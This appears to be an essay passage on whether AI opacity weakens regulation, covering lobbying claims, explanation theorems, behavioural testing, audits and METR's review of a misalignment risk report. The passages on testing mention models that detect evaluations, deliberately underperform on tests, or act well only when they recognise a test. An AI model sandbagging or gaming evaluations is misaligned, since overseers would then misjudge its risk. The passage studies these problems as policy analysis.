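The firm's 2023 letter to President Biden acknowledged that advocates of AI safety rules often point to the black-box problem, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The signatories included Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, used nearly the same sentence in a written statement to a Senate forum on 6 December 2023. Casado (2023), in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, wrote that recent advances "have now solved this problem",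 but didn't name any of them.

Casado's main argument was that open-source AI is safe because thousands or even millions of people can read each line of published code and find the flaws, which "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary". But nobody can read a published model's weights the way a skilled programmer reads code. Outsiders can test and modify the model, but they can't find its flaws by reading it unless someone has solved the black-box problem, so Casado's argument depends on the claim that the problem has been solved.

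Andreessen Horowitz repeated the claim to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. Its *written evidence on Large Language Models* shares much of its wording with the Senate statement. The firm changed "U.S." to "U.K." in several places, but still told the committee that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

Carmack later said he hadn't proofread the letter and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect", but added that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado, a partner at the firm, conceded when pressed that the claim was untrue. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

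The Lords committee and the White House later took positions that suited the firm. In February 2024, the committee criticised the UK government for focusing too much on a narrow view of AI safety and called for it to do more to promote opportunities (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). That July, the White House saw no need to restrict open-source AI for the time being (O'Brien, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, 2024). There is no evidence that the false claim contributed to either position. The firm had also made arguments about competition with China, academic research and the power of large technology companies, any of which could have had more influence.

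The episode counts against premise 5. If saying that nobody understands AI made lawmakers less interested in oversight, a firm that opposed regulation would have had good reason to say it. Instead, the firm treated the claim as its opponents' argument and tried to rebut it. This is only one firm's judgement, though lobbyists have a strong interest in knowing which arguments persuade lawmakers. The claim it denied was also that AI is opaque now, not that it always will be.

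### What the limit theorems imply for regulators

The case against demanding explanations looks strongest when it rests on a proof. Rao argues that some existing rules implicitly require something mathematically impossible. If $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is the length of the shortest explanation of a system $f$ with an error of at most $\delta$, then a rule that allows at most $k$ bits and an error of at most $\delta$ is impossible to satisfy whenever

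$$k < \kappa_f(\delta).$$

Rao concludes that regulators must restrict AI capabilities, accept more than negligible error in explanations of AI, or give up on explanations that people can follow.

The lender that follows the majority rule except on 50 arbitrary forms almost certainly can't be explained perfectly in 200 bits. A regulator could forbid lending rules that don't fit in 200 bits, accept the explanation "majority" and allow an error of 5 percent, or allow a longer explanation that lists the 50 exceptions, which a patient person could still read.

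Rao's trilemma is weaker than it sounds, because the proof doesn't show that the error has to be large. For yes-or-no decisions, an error on a single form is enough to satisfy the trilemma. For a credit score that can take any value on a scale, the error on that form could be arbitrarily small.

Rao's reading of the law is also debatable. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Rao suggests that this may conflict with the requirement that they be accurate. But a credit-scoring system is accurate if it correctly predicts who will repay, whereas Rao's theorem is about how closely an explanation matches the system. An organisation could meet both requirements by using a very accurate system with a rough explanation, as long as the explanation was good enough for the organisation to interpret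 the output.

Rao also holds that a requirement can apply uniformly only if every model in the regulated field can meet it. But regulators often set requirements that some products can't meet, in order to remove those products from use. An emissions limit, for example, is meant to take engines that can't meet it off the road. A requirement to explain credit decisions could likewise force lenders to drop models they can't explain. If Cynthia Rudin is right that readable models usually predict repayment about as well, borrowers and lenders would lose little. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau similarly told lenders, in a circular it has since withdrawn, that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving reasons.

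A company that argued that its model was impossible to explain would also have trouble proving it. It would have to show that no explanation of the model is both short and accurate enough, and no algorithm can determine this in general. Rao's theorem is therefore not much use as a defence in court, although it could be persuasive in lobbying, where its conditions are easier to leave out.

Suzuki and Wang want governance to assume that explanations of AI will never be completely faithful. They call the faithfulness of explanations "always incomplete", but elsewhere they advise institutions to assume that explanations "will continue to be unfaithful", which could also cover false explanations. Suppose a lender refuses a customer a loan and tells her that missed payments counted most against her. The explanation is incomplete but true if they did, and false if her postcode counted most. Suzuki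 and Wang's theorem gives regulators a reason to tolerate incomplete explanations but not false ones, and a law based on the "unfaithful" wording might excuse both.

They also leave open how much faithfulness a regulator can reasonably demand, because the theorem covers only complete faithfulness. They note that a completely faithful explanation may be possible where people can accept a simpler, less capable substitute for the model. A lender in that position could just use the substitute instead of the original.

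The two theorems weaken oversight only if people conclude that, because no short explanation is perfect, no explanation is worth demanding. Rao suggests that regulators specify, for each purpose, which cases an explanation must cover and how much error they will tolerate, with less tolerated for riskier uses. This could be stricter than a general duty of transparency. A company might publish a vague leaflet and claim to be "sufficiently transparent", but to show that its explanations were wrong less than 5 percent of the time, it would have to test them against its model.

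### Checking behaviour instead

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) makes the most sweeping case for ignoring a model's insides. Shen argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an AI system, and that being able to run the system at will is both necessary and sufficient. For example, doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually stop.

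In Shen's account, people trust a model to fulfil a contract, which specifies the tasks, the kinds of case and what counts as success. If test cases resemble the real ones, simple statistics can show how likely the model is to fulfil it. Suppose that a lender's model makes errors at a rate $p$. The chance that it gets through $n$ randomly chosen applications without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

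$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 tests without an error, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that a model's error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, even if no one has looked inside the model. That rate might be fine for a lender, but a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day could make a million errors a day.

The calculation also fails if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked models to tell transcripts of tests from those of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Other researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities when people prompt or train them to.

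Konrad and colleagues therefore don't want regulators to rely on tests alone. They would approve an AI system only for a particular use, since a model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. In one experiment, AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but on one complex problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer. Each use would have to meet six conditions:

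- The real cases fall within the approved use.
- Someone can check the outputs.
- Someone monitors the results after release.
- A named organisation is responsible.
- The people affected can get reasons and appeal.
- Someone can withdraw the system, under conditions set in advance.

Each condition scores 1 if the system meets it and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

$$VC_{\min} = \min(v_1, \dots, v_6).$$

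A lender with excellent tests and monitoring but no way for customers to appeal would score 0 and couldn't use the system. This stops companies from making up for a missing safeguard with a good test result. But the scheme only works if somebody does the checking. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents on AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that only 9 percent included a planned study of how the device performed after release.

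The condition on appeals also makes some explanation necessary again, because a customer can't do much with an appeal without knowing why she was refused. Konrad and colleagues think a lender can meet this need much as the EU's highest court suggested, by telling her what change would have altered the result.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. With access to the weights, they can attack the model more effectively, retrain it and interpret it. Attacks and retraining don't require understanding the model. For example, auditors might use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to produce a harmful answer, or retrain the model briefly to see whether a hidden ability comes back. A company therefore can't justify keeping auditors away from the weights by saying that nobody understands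 its model.

Pessimism about understanding AI can lead people to ask for more audits. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes opacity as a lasting feature of large AI systems and concludes that governments should rely on certification, audits and ways for people to appeal. The model is drug regulation, in which officials use trials, phased approval and monitoring to manage medicines whose effects they can't fully explain. Tran's conclusion conflicts with premise 5, which suggests that a writer who comes close to saying AI can't be understood will lose interest in oversight.

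Tran also warns that such institutions can create new kinds of opacity, because their rules determine who must disclose what to whom. Tran's example is Article 78 of the AI Act, which allows disclosure only when it is "strictly necessary" but doesn't define the phrase. Companies may therefore be able to use trade secrecy to delay or block disclosure.

### What companies know and officials cannot show

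Companies know a good deal about their AI systems that they don't publish. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) accuses the industry of using the story that AI is a black box to blur the difference between what nobody knows and what companies choose to keep secret. A company knows what data it trained a model on, how it chose that data, and what is in the system prompt, a set of instructions it adds to users' messages, usually without showing users. Elon Musk promised that his chatbot Grok would seek the truth about the universe, but Salvaggio says its distinctive character came from a line in the system prompt telling it to give "truthful and based insights". He calls keeping such information from the public "just a policy decision".

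Salvaggio is less convincing when he says we know how language models work because we know they link words statistically. That is a little like saying we know how a chess champion wins because we know she compares moves. But he accepts that nobody can trace how a model arrives at specific associations, and his complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on whether we know how the models work. Lawmakers could require companies to publish system prompts without waiting for progress in interpretability.

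If lawmakers hear "black box" and assume nobody could answer their questions, they may fail to ask for information that companies already have. Premise 5 could plausibly come true this way, even if the speaker says only that AI isn't understood yet. But Salvaggio doesn't give an example of lawmakers who made this mistake.

In some ways, AI systems are easier to inspect than the officials whose work they take over. A government can test a model on the same case a thousand times in an afternoon, changing only the applicant's surname, but a benefits officer can't forget a case and decide it afresh. Shen points out that even a model that uses random numbers will repeat its answer if the tester fixes those numbers.

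In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could make American government easier to oversee. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. Courts have long struggled to check agencies' technical decisions, and Caputo quotes Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens as saying, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Under Caputo's proposals, an agency would keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A big enough change to the system would count as a change to the rule it applies and require the same public process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI to a set standard.

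Caputo also raises a more speculative possibility, that interpretability and related research might one day allow checks that are "impossible with human administrators". If that research succeeds, it would answer a common complaint that regulators hold AI to a higher standard than people, because a higher standard could be reasonable if AI can meet it and people can't. Konrad and colleagues raise a version of this complaint when they call demands to understand a model's mechanism a different standard from the one applied to human experts.

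### Which duties need a view inside

Current laws require several kinds of knowledge about AI systems. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

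| Duty | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (SB 53) | Its own plans and procedures |
| Report serious incidents (SB 53) | What happened |
| Undergo an annual audit (SB 315) | What it did, with records to prove it |
| Make output interpretable (AI Act, Article 13) | What the output means and when it is unreliable |
| Explain a decision to the person affected (AI Act, Article 86) | What part the system played and what mainly led to the decision |

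A developer can meet the American duties without understanding how its model works internally. An incident report, for example, can accurately describe what a model did even if nobody yet knows why. But meeting these duties also reveals less about what the model will do next. A company could publish an honest framework, follow it and pass its audit even though its model has a dangerous tendency that nobody has noticed.

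Article 86 comes closest to requiring an explanation of a system's internal workings. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system, such as one that rates creditworthiness, to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the role is usually easy. A phone company that uses a credit agency's scores, for example, knows whether it refused a customer automatically or had an employee consider the score. Explaining the main elements may require the company to find out what caused the score. The duty falls on the organisation that used the system, so the phone company might be unable to explain a score because the credit agency won't share its model, even if the agency understands the model.

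None of the duties in the table requires a complete account of what happens inside a model, so the limit theorems don't make any of them impossible to meet. If the claim that nobody can understand AI means only that nobody can explain a whole network, it is not a reason for lawmakers to repeal these duties.

### A verdict without full understanding

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed that outsiders can assess a developer's safety claim even when nobody fully understands the model. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend, known as misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such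 harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Confidential examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Seeing them changed METR's view, even though nobody had made the models easier to understand.

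An example with invented numbers shows how METR could reach a verdict without being sure of the models' aims. Suppose that there is a 20 percent chance that a model has dangerous aims, and a 0.1 percent chance that a model with such aims could cause a catastrophe. The risk is then

$$0.2 \times 0.001 = 0.0002,$$

or 1 in 5,000. Even if the model certainly had dangerous aims, the risk would be only 1 in 1,000, so an evaluator who is sure that the model's abilities are limited can call the risk low while knowing very little about its aims.

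If a later model has a 10 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the same uncertainty about its aims makes the risk 2 percent. The evaluator would then need strong evidence that the aims were safe, the kind METR found lacking. Behavioural tests might not provide it, because a capable model with dangerous aims would have a reason to behave well whenever it recognised a test.
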